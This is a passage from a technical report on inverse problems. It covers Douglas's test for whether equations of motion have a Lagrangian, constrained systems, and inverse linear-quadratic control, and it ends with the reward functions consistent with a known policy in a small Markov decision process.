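Helmholtz's original conditions apply to equations as written, which is why the damped oscillator met them only after multiplication by an exponential. *The Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations for Discrete Systems* (Barbero-Liñán, Farré Puiggalí and colleagues, 2017) gives another example, the pair e^(x″−x) − 1 = 0 and y″ − y = 0. The first equation has the same solutions as x″ = x, so the motions have the Lagrangian ½(x′² + y′² + x² + y²), but the pair fails these conditions because of the exponential. Someone who infers an objective from behaviour sees the motions and not a particular way of writing the equations, so the multiplier version is the relevant one here.

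### Douglas's test

The algebraic condition is one equation in three unknowns. Douglas obtained two more by differentiating it twice with respect to time, since a condition that holds at every moment of every motion has derivatives that must hold too. When the forces do not depend on velocity, p, q and r are constant along a motion, so only the coefficients change. The first row of the resulting 3 × 3 coefficient matrix contains A, B and C, the second contains their first derivatives, and the third contains their second derivatives. Forces that depend on velocity add correction terms to each row. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent equations. Once a derivative adds no independent equation, later derivatives add none either, so there is no need to go beyond the third row.

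For motion in straight lines (y″ = 0 and z″ = 0), every coefficient is zero, so the rank is zero and the algebraic condition does not restrict the multiplier. Any function of the two velocities is a Lagrangian, as long as pr − q² is not zero. Examples are ½(y′² + z′²), the product y′z′, and √(1 + y′² + z′²), whose integral is the length of the path in a space with axes t, y and z.

The pair y″ = z², z″ = y² is much more restrictive. Here ∂F/∂z = 2z and ∂G/∂y = 2y, while the other two derivatives are zero. After division by 2, the rows are

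- (−z, 0, y)
- (−z′, 0, y′)
- (−y², 0, z²)

The third row uses the equations of motion to replace z″ by y² and y″ by z². The middle column is zero and the first two rows are independent unless zy′ = yz′, so the rank is 2. The first two rows force p = r = 0 and leave q free. The second Helmholtz condition now requires that q not depend on velocity, and the third that it stay constant along every motion, so q is simply a number. With q = 1, the Lagrangian is

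L = y′z′ + y³/3 + z³/3.

In its Euler-Lagrange equations, varying y gives the equation for z, z″ = y², and varying z gives the equation for y, y″ = z². Any other Lagrangian for this pair is a multiple of this one plus a term that depends only on the end points.

A small change to the equations removes even that one. For y″ = y² + z², z″ = y the rows are

- (−2z, 2y, 1)
- (−2z′, 2y′, 0)
- (−2y, 2(y² + z²), 0)

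The determinant is 4yy′ − 4(y² + z²)z′, which is not zero for a typical position and velocity, so the rank is 3. The only solution is therefore p = q = r = 0, and the pair has no Lagrangian.

Mathematicians had long presumed that pairs with no Lagrangian were common, because a Lagrangian is one unknown function that has to satisfy two Euler-Lagrange equations. But as Douglas pointed out, nobody had produced a pair that certainly lacked one. In the 1920s D. R. Davis had reduced the problem to the same equations for the multipliers, but he could not solve them. With the determinant, one can construct any number of examples.

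### Counting the Lagrangians

Douglas measured the size of a family of Lagrangians by the number of arbitrary functions in it, leaving out scale and end-point terms. For one coordinate, the family always has one arbitrary function of two arguments. For straight lines in two coordinates, it has two arbitrary functions of three arguments and two of two arguments.

These functions are starting data for the multiplier. We may choose p freely as a function of y and y′ with the other variables set to zero, and r as a function of z and z′. We may also choose q as a function of y, z and y′, and ∂q/∂z′ as a function of z, y′ and z′. As long as pr − q² is not zero at the starting point, the Helmholtz conditions then determine the multiplier matrix near that point. The amount of freedom depends more on the number of arguments than on the number of functions, because a function of k arguments has roughly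 Nᵏ/k! Taylor coefficients up to degree N. For large N, one function of three arguments therefore has more coefficients than any fixed number of functions of two.

| Equations | Rank | Lagrangians, apart from scale and end-point terms |
|---|---|---|
| y″ = 0, z″ = 0 | 0 | two functions of three arguments and two of two |
| y″ = −y, z″ = −4z | 1 | two functions of two arguments |
| y″ = z, z″ = 0 | 1 | two functions of two arguments |
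| y″ = (1 + y′² + z′²)/y, z″ = 0 | 1 | one function of two arguments and one of one |
| y″ = z², z″ = y² | 2 | one |
| y″ = y² + z², z″ = 0 | 2 | none |
| y″ = y² + z², z″ = y | 3 | none |

The second row describes two separate springs of different stiffness. The algebraic condition reduces to q = 0, so every Lagrangian is the sum of one for the first spring and one for the second, each with its own arbitrary function. The fourth row describes catenaries, the curves of hanging chains, if we read t as a horizontal distance.

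Rank 0 guarantees a Lagrangian and rank 3 rules one out, but at ranks 1 and 2 a Lagrangian may or may not exist. Two pairs in the table have rank 2, and only one of them has a Lagrangian. At rank 2 the algebraic equations fix the ratios of p, q and r for each position and velocity. For y″ = y² + z², z″ = 0 these equations are zp = yq and z′p = y′q, which force p = q = 0 and leave only r. Then pr − q² is zero, so a Lagrangian could determine the motion of z but not that of y. When the ratios make pr − q² nonzero, the only remaining unknown is a common factor. The other Helmholtz conditions determine how this factor varies in every direction. If these requirements are consistent, the Lagrangian is unique, and if they contradict each other, there is none.

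At rank 1 Douglas had to distinguish several more cases. In the class that contains the catenaries, the outcome depends on how many independent equations a certain auxiliary system has. With four, the Lagrangians form the family in the table. With five, the family depends on a single function of two arguments, and with six there is no Lagrangian. In the hardest class, the family depends on at most two functions of one argument. Do and Prince describe Douglas's treatment of that class as not entirely complete.

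The failure at rank 2 also shows that adding two forces can give a system with no Lagrangian, even when each force alone gives a system that has one. The pair y″ = y², z″ = 0 has the Lagrangian ½y′² + ½z′² + y³/3, and the pair y″ = z², z″ = 0 has the Lagrangian y′z′ + z³/3. When both forces act on y, the pair becomes y″ = y² + z², z″ = 0, which has no Lagrangian.

Small changes to the forces can also change the answer. Two identical springs, y″ = −y and z″ = −z, have rank 0. Besides the textbook Lagrangian, they have y′z′ − yz, which couples them. If the stiffnesses differ at all, q must be zero and no coupled Lagrangian exists. If the springs are identical but a weak extra force ε(y² + z²) acts on the first, the algebraic condition becomes zp = yq, as in the rank 2 failure, and no Lagrangian exists for any nonzero ε. An observer who measures forces with finite precision therefore cannot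 tell whether such a system has a very large family of exact Lagrangians or none.

### A unique Lagrangian whose motions are never minimal

Even when an observer finds exactly one objective for a system, the system may not minimise it. The pair y″ = z², z″ = y² is an example.

The velocity term in its Lagrangian is y′z′. This is positive when the two velocities have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so it is indefinite. Consider the motion in which both coordinates stay at zero from time 0 to time 1, with an action of 0. Two small detours have the same end points:

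- With y = z = 0.1 sin πt, the action is about +0.0496.
- With y = 0.1 sin πt and z = −0.1 sin πt, the action is about −0.0493.

The action is stationary along the real motion, but one detour raises it and the other lowers it. An agent seeking a low action would therefore take the second detour rather than follow the real motion.

The same is true of every motion of this pair, over any length of time. If we add a small, rapid wiggle to both coordinates, the change in the velocity term grows with the square of the wiggle's frequency, so at a high enough frequency it is larger than all the other changes combined. The action then rises if the two wiggles are equal and falls if they are opposite. Reversing the sign of L swaps these two effects, and adding an end-point term changes neither. Since there are no other Lagrangians, the pair has no objective that its motions minimise or maximise.

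This failure is more serious than the spring's. The spring's motion stops minimising the action after half a period, but shorter stretches do minimise it. Any single equation allows a positive multiplier, and with that choice short enough pieces of each motion minimise the action among nearby paths. Requiring minimality over short times therefore excludes no system with one coordinate, but with two coordinates it can exclude every Lagrangian, even when there are many. For example, for y″ = z, z″ = 0 the algebraic condition is p = 0, so pr − q² = −q². The family has two arbitrary functions, but every member is indefinite.

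Douglas wrote "min" in his variational problem but required only that pr − q² be nonzero, which allows either sign. A minimising agent would need the matrix to be positive definite, or at least never indefinite, along its path. Designers of controllers want a cost that the controller actually minimises, so they have to impose positivity as a separate requirement. A Lagrangian can be unique without meeting that requirement, so its uniqueness is no evidence of a minimising agent.

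### More than two equations

For decades Douglas's solution did not extend even to three equations. *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (Do and Prince, 2016) proposed a scheme for any number of equations. It starts from a matrix Φ instead of the rank of Douglas's matrix. In its general form, the algebraic condition requires the product of the multiplier matrix and Φ to be symmetric. If the forces do not depend on velocity, Φ is minus the matrix of their derivatives with respect to position, and a small displacement along one of its eigenvectors changes the force along the same line.

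The scheme has four main cases, depending on whether Φ is a multiple of the identity, has n distinct real eigenvalues, is diagonalisable with repeated eigenvalues, or is not diagonalisable. In the first case, which includes the equations for straight lines, a Lagrangian always exists, and the multiplier contains n arbitrary functions of n + 1 variables.

If the eigenvalues are distinct, the multiplier is diagonal in the eigenvector basis, so it has n unknown entries instead of n(n + 1)/2. An integrable eigenvector direction has two conserved quantities of its own, as an uncoupled coordinate does. If all n directions are integrable, Lagrangians exist and depend on n arbitrary functions of two variables. If exactly two are not integrable, a Lagrangian may or may not exist, and any family of Lagrangians depends on n − 2 such functions.

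Do and Prince also found a limit on how much work it takes to detect a failure. As in Douglas's test, repeated differentiation produces new conditions on the multiplier. If k directions are not integrable and the process has not settled after k steps, no invertible multiplier exists.

Two of their examples with three coordinates resemble Douglas's pairs. The system x″ = tz, y″ = 0, z″ = x has the Lagrangian x′z′ + x²/2 + tz²/2, to which we can add any Lagrangian of the free coordinate y. The part for x and z is fixed apart from scale and end-point terms, and its velocity term is again indefinite. The system x″ = xy′, y″ = x′, z″ = 0 has no Lagrangian. Its first two equations have rank 3 under Douglas's test, and adding the free coordinate z does not make a Lagrangian possible.

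The scheme organises the problem but does not completely solve it. Do and Prince observe that when Φ has real eigenvalues, they are usually distinct, and that usually none of the directions is integrable. Their completed results therefore cover special systems, but these include many equations that have Lagrangians.

Barbero-Liñán and colleagues moved the problem to discrete time, where a path is a sequence of positions and the action is a sum of terms that each depend on two successive positions. They proved discrete versions of the criteria for whether a Lagrangian exists, mainly to improve numerical simulation. Their action has the same form as an undiscounted return whose rewards depend on the current and next states, but a path only has to make the action stationary rather than maximize it.

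### Forces that a constraint hides

So far the system could have any velocity at any position, whereas the velocity of a wheel or skate is restricted. A skate can reach any point on the ice, but at each moment it can move only along its blade. Physicists call a restriction on velocities nonholonomic if it does not follow from a restriction on positions.

The motion of a system like this does not generally make an action stationary. The standard rule, the Lagrange-d'Alembert principle, adds a reaction force to the Euler-Lagrange equations. This force keeps the velocity within the constraint and does no work in any allowed direction. The inverse problem is to find a Lagrangian that gives the observed motion once we add the reaction force. Prince, Mestdag and Martín de Diego (2026), in *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints*, show that this version is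 considerably more ambiguous than the original problem.

Their main illustration is a free particle of unit mass in three dimensions with the constraint z′ = xy′. At each point the allowed velocities are combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, x), so the reaction must have the form λ(0, −x, 1). The equations of motion are x″ = 0, y″ = −λx and z″ = λ. Differentiating the constraint gives z″ = x′y′ + xy″, and so

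λ = x′y′/(1 + x²) and y″ = −xx′y′/(1 + x²).

Now give the particle a different Lagrangian,

L = ½(x′² + y′² + z′²) + (xy − z)x′.

(The paper prints xy + z, which fits the constraint z′ = −xy′.) The new term produces a force like that of a magnetic field, with components z′ − xy′, xx′ and −x′. Under the constraint, the first component is zero. The other two are −x′ times (−x, 1), so the force is parallel to the reaction. λ increases by x′ to cancel it, and the particle moves just as before.

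The force is real, however, and removing the constraint reveals it. Start the particle at the origin with velocity (1, 0, 0). Under the constraint, it travels along the x-axis at constant speed with either Lagrangian, so a record of that trajectory alone cannot distinguish them. Without the constraint, the free particle continues along the axis forever, while the other curves away at once and its x-coordinate never exceeds about 0.91. A force gauge on the constraint could also distinguish the two Lagrangians, since it would read zero for the free particle and √(1 + x²) for the other.

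This example is one of many. If the Lagrangian consists of ordinary kinetic energy, a potential and a magnetic term, unconstrained motion in straight lines requires the magnetic field to be zero. Under the constraint, the field's z-component only has to equal x times its y-component at each point.

The observer cannot determine other parts of the Lagrangian either. We can add any multiple of (z′ − xy′)², a penalty for breaking the constraint. The particle never breaks the constraint, so its motion does not depend on the size of the penalty. We can also multiply the kinetic energy in y and z by any nonzero constant b, giving ½(x′² + by′² + bz′²), without changing the constrained motion. Since b can even be negative, the observer cannot tell whether the velocity term is definite.

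A constraint can also reveal a difference that free motion hides. The Lagrangians ½(x′² + y′² + z′²) and ½(x′² + y′² + 2z′²) both give straight lines. Under z′ = xy′ the second gives

y″ = −2xx′y′/(1 + 2x²),

so when x = 1 the deceleration in y is two-thirds of x′y′ instead of one-half. The constraint works here like the push on the spring, and it too separates the Lagrangians only if they stay the same when the constraint comes on.

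Prince and colleagues regard this second ambiguity as highly undesirable, so when they ask whether a Lagrangian exists, they require it to have ordinary kinetic energy. A constrained system may then have no such Lagrangian. For a particle in three dimensions, with a constraint that is linear in the velocities apart from a possible constant term, such a Lagrangian exists only if the accelerations are polynomials of degree at most two in the velocities. This rules out a drag force proportional to the cube of the velocity. The condition is not sufficient, and as of June 2026 there was no classification of constrained systems comparable to Douglas's.

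## A linear controller and the quadratic costs that explain it

Motions in mechanics only have to make an action stationary, but a controller has to minimise a cost. Under this stronger requirement, even a single equation can fail the existence test. In 1964 Kalman asked when a linear control system is optimal, a question with the same two parts as Douglas's problem. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) describes these as deciding whether a given feedback law is optimal for some quadratic cost, and then finding every such cost.

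In the simplest case, the state x changes at the rate ẋ = ax + bu, where u is the control input. The feedback law u = −kx makes the input proportional to the state, with gain k. The cost is the integral of qx² + ru² over all future time, where the weight q ≥ 0 penalises distance from zero and the weight r > 0 penalises effort. A controller that minimises such a cost is a linear-quadratic regulator.

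### Some stabilising laws are not optimal

For any number p, the quantity px² changes at the rate 2px(ax + bu). This lets us complete the square:

qx² + ru² = r(u + kx)² − d(px²)/dt, with k = bp/r,

provided that q + 2ap − b²p²/r = 0. If the controller has to bring x to zero, the last term adds px(0)² to the cost whatever the controller does on the way. The rest of the cost is smallest when u = −kx. Substituting p = rk/b into the condition gives

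q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

Let a = b = 1, so that x grows exponentially without control and any gain above 1 stabilises it. A gain of 3 gives q/r = 3, so this law is optimal for 3x² + u². A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the system, but it needs q/r = −0.75, so no cost with q ≥ 0 explains it. Kalman answered no to the first part of the question, as *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts, because a feedback law can stabilise a linear system without being optimal for any meaningful quadratic cost.

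The formula for q/r can be written as [(a − bk)² − a²]/b², which is non-negative only if the controlled state changes at least as fast as the uncontrolled one. With k = 1.5, disturbances die out at rate 0.5 but would grow at rate 1 without control, so q/r is negative.

This failure depends on requiring q to be nonnegative. Among inputs that bring x to zero, the law u = −1.5x minimises −0.75x² + u², a cost that rewards distance from zero. An observer who allowed negative q would find an objective for every stabilising gain in this example, so the test would again exclude none of them.

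With two states the test excludes some familiar motions. Take a unit mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, pushed by a force u, so that ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. Engineers call this system the double integrator. Let the law be u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ and the cost

q₁x₁² + 2q₁₂x₁x₂ + q₂x₂² + u².

Completing the square as before gives q₁ = k₁² and q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁, so a law can be optimal only if k₂² ≥ 2k₁. Gains of (1, 1) violate this condition. Starting from rest, the mass overshoots the target by about 16% of its initial distance under these gains, but by no more than about 4% under any law that meets the condition.

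An ordinary spring pushes the mass with the force −x₁, which corresponds to gains of (1, 0). These gains would require q₂ = −2, so no cost of this form makes the spring optimal, even though it has infinitely many Lagrangians. A spring with enough friction does pass the test. For example, x″ + 2x′ + x = 0 describes both a damped spring and a mass under a controller with gains (1, 2). Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a system is pursuing a goal.

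The test can still be useful when we already know a demonstrator is regulating a system. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) fitted feedback laws to noisy demonstrations and required each fitted law to be optimal for some quadratic cost. In simulations with four states and two inputs, ordinary fitting sometimes produced a controller with infinite cost when there were few demonstrations. The constrained fit never did, because a law that passes the test is stable. The method did not need to find the right cost, and Palan and colleagues point out that the cost is not unique even up to scale.

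### The free cross term

For the gains (1, 2), the double integrator's cost must have q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2. The remaining coefficient, q₁₂, can take any value from −√2 to √2, the range that keeps the state cost non-negative. It is free to vary because 2x₁x₂ is the time derivative of x₁², so for a mass that comes to rest at the origin, the cross term integrates to −q₁₂x₁(0)² whatever path the mass takes.

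Watching this controller for longer cannot determine q₁₂. But suppose the system changes so that the position also decays by itself, with ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂. Costs that agreed on the old system now require different controllers:

| Cross term q₁₂ | Optimal gains when ẋ₁ = x₂ | Optimal gains when ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 2) | (−0.24, 1.24) |
| 0 | (1, 2) | (0.19, 1.54) |
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.50, 1.73) |

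Under the new dynamics, 2x₁x₂ equals 2x₁² plus the time derivative of x₁². Setting q₁₂ = 1 therefore has the same effect as raising q₁ from 1 to 3, and setting q₁₂ = −1 the same effect as lowering it to −1. In the second case, even the response to x₁ changes sign.

A machine that infers the wrong cost can perform worse than necessary, even if that cost explains the original behaviour perfectly. If the true cost has q₁₂ = 1 and the machine uses the gains for q₁₂ = 0, then starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it incurs a cost of about 0.416, which is about 11% above the minimum of 0.374.

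Systems in discrete time have the same freedom. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) studies agents that minimise their average cost over infinitely many steps. In its example, each step adds u to x₁ and the old x₁ to x₂, and the cost is x₂² + u². Adding α(x₁² + 2x₁x₂) to the cost, for a small positive α, leaves the optimal control law unchanged. The added term is the change in αx₂² over one step, α[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₂²], so its sum over the steps telescopes. The random disturbances in the model add only a constant to the average.

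Zhang and Ringh prove that the state cost is generally not identifiable in this setting, even when the observer knows the control cost, and they give the exact condition under which identification fails. When it fails, their estimator still recovers the correct gain, and therefore the behaviour, as the data grow.

An addition of this kind comes from a quadratic function of the state that the input cannot change directly. For the mass, x₁² is such a function because the force acts only on the velocity. With n states and m independent inputs, these functions have (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 free coefficients, which gives one for the mass and six for a system with four states and a single input.

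### What the quadratic assumption hides

So far we have looked only for quadratic costs. With one state and one input, the controller then determines the cost up to a scale factor. If we also allow costs that aren't quadratic, even the simplest controller is optimal for a very large family of them.

Let ẋ = u and u = −x, and consider

m(x, u)(u + x)² − 2xu,

where m is any positive function. The last term is the time derivative of −x², so for inputs that bring x to zero the total cost is x(0)² plus the integral of m(u + x)². The integrand is zero when u = −x and positive otherwise. Every such cost therefore has the same optimal law.

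Choosing m = 1 gives the familiar cost x² + u². Choosing m = 1 + x² adds x²(u + x)², which penalises departures from the law more heavily when x is far from zero. The controller never departs from the law, so its behaviour contains no information about the size of the penalty.

The function m plays the same role in control as the multiplier M does in mechanics, though this comparison is this report's own argument, not a theorem from either field. M can vary from place to place without changing the motions. Similarly, m, which weights the squared departure from the feedback law, can vary without changing the law. On the optimal path, the second derivative of the cost with respect to u is 2m, just as M is the second derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to velocity.

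M only has to be nonzero, but m must be positive because the controller minimises its cost. M must also satisfy a differential equation along each motion, while m can be any positive function, so control is the more ambiguous problem in this respect.

The ambiguity again affects predictions for a changed system. Suppose that x now tends to grow by itself, with ẋ = x + u, and that m depends only on x. Bellman's equation then gives m(u + x)² = 2x², and the stabilising solution is

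u = −(1 + √(2/m))x.

At x = 3, the cost with m = 1 requires an input of about −7.24, while the cost with m = 1 + x² requires only about −4.34. Near x = 0 the two control laws almost agree, so a trial with small disturbances would not reveal the difference.

Control is more ambiguous partly because the controller shows fewer motions than a mechanical system would. Since u = ẋ, the cost x² + u² is the Lagrangian ẋ² + x². Its Euler-Lagrange equation is x″ = x, with solutions

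x = Ae⁻ᵗ + Beᵗ.

An agent that minimises its cost over an infinite future never uses the growing part, so B is always zero. The observer sees only the decaying extremals, not the full set that Douglas assumed.

The other extremals would exclude many choices of m. For m = 1 + x², with v for velocity, the Euler-Lagrange equation is

x″ = x + x(x² − v²)/(1 + x²).

This agrees with x″ = x whenever v = −x, which is the only case the agent shows, but at x = 1 and v = 0 it gives an acceleration of 1.5 instead of 1. Even the full set of extremals would not determine that m = 1, because x″ = x is a single equation and has infinitely many Lagrangians.

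### A deadline can reveal more

An agent with a finite horizon does show some of the missing half. Suppose the agent minimises the integral of x² + u² up to a time T, with no further cost for where it finishes. The optimal gain at time t is tanh(T − t), which is nearly 1 when the deadline is far away and falls to 0 at the deadline. The state follows

x(t) = x(0) cosh(T − t)/cosh T,

which is a mixture of the decaying and growing exponentials.

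With a finite horizon, observed behaviour can also determine the cross term. Since x₁(T) is no longer always zero, adding 2q₁₂x₁x₂ to the running cost changes how much the total cost depends on x₁(T). Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, tested this on a double integrator with a one-second horizon and no terminal cost. From 500 sampled pairs of states and optimal inputs, their method recovered the true cost, 2x₁² + ½x₁x₂ + x₂² + u², including the cross term.

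But if the terminal cost is also unknown, more than one set of costs again explains the same controller. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, show that one can add to the running cost a term whose integral depends only on the end points, and cancel its final value in the terminal cost. For the mass, this means adding 2τx₁x₂ to the running cost and subtracting τx₁(T)² from the terminal cost. They call this potential shaping, as in reinforcement learning. To remove the ambiguity, they assume that the terminal cost is a known multiple of the state cost.

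*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that the controlled dynamics at every step determine the state cost if the horizon N is at least n + 2, where n is the number of states. When there are fewer inputs than states, a uniqueness result like this must hold the terminal cost fixed, because otherwise the observer could move part of the running cost into it.

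Yu and Ni remark that when there are as many independent inputs as states, only the common scale of the cost remains free. Systems that split into separate parts are an exception. For example, if two scalar systems do not interact and have costs c₁(x₁² + u₁²) and c₂(x₂² + u₂²), their gains do not depend on the positive constants c₁ and c₂. The behaviour therefore does not show how the agent would trade one system's cost against the other's. Douglas's two separate springs had separate Lagrangians for the same reason. Yu and Ni's uniqueness theorem still holds, because its condition excludes such systems.

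Observed behaviour may also fail to determine the relative costs of different inputs. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the state and terminal costs and wants to find the matrix of control costs. The answer is unique exactly when no fixed linear combination of the inputs is zero throughout the horizon. Suppose a vehicle has two identical engines pushing in the same direction, and the controller always uses them equally. We can add any positive multiple of (u₁ − u₂)² to the cost without changing the behaviour, because the added term is always zero. The penalty for breaking a skate's constraint was undetectable for the same reason.

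### Unique in theory, hard to recover in practice

A proof of uniqueness assumes perfect data. With noisy data, we need to know whether the problem is well conditioned, meaning small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer.

This can fail badly for the scalar agent with a deadline. The growing exponential, which carries the extra information, enters the trajectory with a weight of about e⁻²ᵀ, or about 0.018 for a horizon of T = 2 and only 2 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10. With the longer horizon, the gain stays within 1% of its infinite-horizon value until about 2.65 time units before the deadline. By then x has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its starting value, and even slight measurement noise would hide the signal.

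*Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents* (2021) reports a failure of this kind. The true cost is the unique solution of its optimisation problem, but for some systems it is hard to find numerically. The recovered gains are still correct to numerical precision, which is enough to predict the agents' behaviour, according to the paper. As the double integrator example showed, correct gains may no longer be enough once the dynamics change.

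The observer's task is harder still when the dynamics are unknown, because whether the behaviour is optimal for any admissible cost depends on the dynamics we assume. Suppose we observe a constant gain of 3 and a state that decays at rate 2, so that a − 3b = −2. If a = b = 1, then q/r = 3. If a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, then q/r = 15. If a = 4 and b = 2, then q/r = −3, so no admissible cost explains the behaviour.

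A gain that varies with time can resolve this, because each new value of k gives another equation for a and b. Yu and Ni base their method on this variation and provide three indices that measure whether the data are rich enough to recover the gain, separate the dynamics from the control, and identify the cost. If an index is close to zero, the corresponding step amplifies noise.

The simulations tested the method on a randomly generated system with four states and two inputs. The table gives the average errors over 30 trials. The first two error columns are relative errors in the inferred dynamics and costs, and the last compares the trajectories of the resulting controller with the expert's.

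| Data | Dynamics error | Cost error | Trajectory mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second horizon, 16 trajectories | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.0007 |
| 0.2-second horizon, 8 trajectories, starts five times closer to zero | 1.936 | 0.677 | 0.102 |
| 2-second horizon, 12 trajectories, cost fitted to the first 0.09 seconds | 0.066 | 0.658 | 0.525 |

The second setting changes the horizon, the number of trajectories and the starting states, so it does not isolate the effect of a short horizon. The third is more informative. The inferred dynamics are almost as good as in the first setting, but the inferred cost is badly wrong. The scalar agent's behaviour suggests a reason. Over the first 0.09 time units of a horizon of 2, its gain falls only from 0.964 to 0.957, so the early part of its record hardly differs from an infinite-horizon agent's.

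The last two settings have similar cost errors, but the trajectory mismatch is about five times larger in the third. A single number for the cost error is therefore a poor guide to the error in behaviour. The controllers also ran over different horizons, which may account for part of the gap.

More data helps if it contains the right information. In another of Yu and Ni's simulations, with two masses joined by springs and dampers and moderate noise, raising the number of demonstrations from 30 to 1,000 reduced the cost error from 6.4% to 1.6%. For a chain of six masses, the error fell from 11% to 2.4%.

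### When the answer depends on the list of candidates

For nonlinear systems, the observer usually has to choose a class of costs before searching it for one that fits. Rouot and Lasserre's examples show how much the result can depend on this choice.

In one of them, an agent starts somewhere in a disc and has to reach the edge, moving in any direction at a speed of at most 1. To leave as soon as possible, it should go straight outwards at full speed. But the same control law is optimal if the running cost is ‖x‖ᵖ, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre and p is any natural number. With p = 0 the agent minimises time, and with p = 2 it mainly avoids spending time near the edge. These two costs would lead to different behaviour if a wall blocked the agent's path. With p = 0 it would take the shortest way round, while with p = 2 it would accept a longer route that stayed closer to the centre.

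Rouot and Lasserre approximate the cost and the value function by polynomials and minimise a bound on how far the demonstrations are from optimal. With a value function of degree 2, the method returned an approximation of the cost ‖x‖. With degree 12, it returned ‖x‖². The demonstrations fit both costs equally well, so the choice of degree determined which one the method returned.

Another example produced a cost with no physical meaning. An agent had to reach the origin in minimum time, and again always moved at full speed, so that u₁² + u₂² = 1. When the class of costs included fourth powers of the inputs, the method returned (1 − u₁² − u₂²)². This cost is zero along every path at full speed, including the demonstrations, so an agent minimising it would have no reason to prefer the direct route to a long detour.

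The meaningless cost fitted better by the method's own measure, with an error of 0 compared with 0.044 for the best approximation to minimum time in the smaller class. Rouot and Lasserre suggest that a small error supports the chosen class and a large error indicates that the class is too small. Their advice about large errors is sound. In their double integrator example, removing the u² term from the candidates raised the error from almost zero to 0.31. But a small error can also mean that the class is large enough to contain a cost that explains nothing.

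Researchers disagree about how narrow the class of candidate costs should be. In *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014) argue that earlier methods restricted the candidates too much. Their method searches a much larger set of polynomials, and its numerical version favours those with few terms. Rouot and Lasserre reply that the observer does not know in advance how strongly to favour simplicity, and that a small list of candidates gave more accurate results on the same examples. With either method, the observer has to supply information that the trajectories lack.

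The problem is much easier if the observer knows which functions make up the cost. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, Yu and Wang (2026) assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known convex functions of the trajectory, plus a fixed penalty on the control, and that each input has upper and lower limits. They prove that if every small change in the weights changes the observed behaviour to first order, no other weights near the true ones fit that behaviour. If the fit also worsens quickly enough as the weights move away from their true values, the error in the weights is at most proportional to the noise.

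Both results are local, so a quite different set of weights could fit equally well. Limits on the inputs can also remove information. If the best input stays at its upper limit throughout, and would stay there after a small change in the weights, a range of costs produces exactly the same behaviour.

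## One agent in one environment: the rewards that fit a fully known policy

With nonlinear controllers, an observer had to choose a class of candidate cost functions before searching it. The observer can skip this step when an agent has finitely many states and actions, because a short formula gives every reward function that fits the agent's policy.

A small example shows how the formula works. There are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Moving always takes the agent to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent moves at A and stays at B. Suppose the observer knows the policy and the dynamics exactly, so any remaining doubt about the reward does not come from a shortage of data.

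### A perfectly optimal agent

In their 2000 paper, Ng and Russell considered rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the vector of these rewards, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that always takes action a. The value of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would lead to something better. The current state's reward is the same for every action, so only the value of the next state matters, and the condition is

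(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality must hold in every state.

In the example, staying at B forever is worth r(B)/(1 − 0.9) = 10r(B), and starting from A is worth r(A) + 9r(B). In both states the observed action leads to B and the alternative leads to A. Both inequalities therefore require B to be worth at least as much as A, which simplifies to

r(B) ≥ r(A).

This is all we can infer about the two rewards from the policy. The zero reward satisfies the condition with equality. Requiring a strict inequality would exclude it but still allow a reward of 0 at A and 0.001 at B.

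To cover rewards that also depend on the action, let v(s) be the optimal value of state s. The shortfall of an action is d(s,a) = v(s) − r(s,a) − γE[v(s′)], where E is the average over possible next states. Rearranging gives

r(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − d(s,a).

Bellman's equation makes the shortfall d zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. Conversely, any function v, combined with any d that is zero for the observed actions and positive for the rest, gives a reward that satisfies Bellman's equation with v as the value function. For γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so v is the optimal value function and the observed actions are the optimal ones. The formula therefore gives exactly the rewards that fit.

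For the two-state agent, the four rewards are

- moving from A: v(A) − 0.9v(B)
- staying at A: 0.1v(A) − d(A, stay)
- staying at B: 0.1v(B)
- moving from B: v(B) − 0.9v(A) − d(B, move)

There are four rewards and four free numbers, and the policy fixes none of these numbers, requiring only that two of them be positive. If we require the reward to be the same for both actions in each state, both shortfalls become 0.9(r(B) − r(A)), and requiring them to be positive gives the strict form of Ng and Russell's condition.

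Together, the first two terms of the formula form an end-point term, which is potential shaping with Φ = −v. Multiplying the third term by any positive function m(s,a) does not change the optimal policy. This function is the discrete counterpart of the weight m in the linear controller's cost, and so of a multiplier in mechanics. Raising the reward of the courier's direct route from 6 to 7.9 was a change of this kind, because it reduced the shortfall from 2 to 0.1.

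As with the courier, the size of the shortfall determines how the agent responds to a toll. Suppose the agent has to pay c each time it moves from A. If it waits one more step at A, it loses the shortfall d(A, stay) but saves 0.1c by postponing the toll. It therefore keeps moving only while the toll is below ten times the shortfall.

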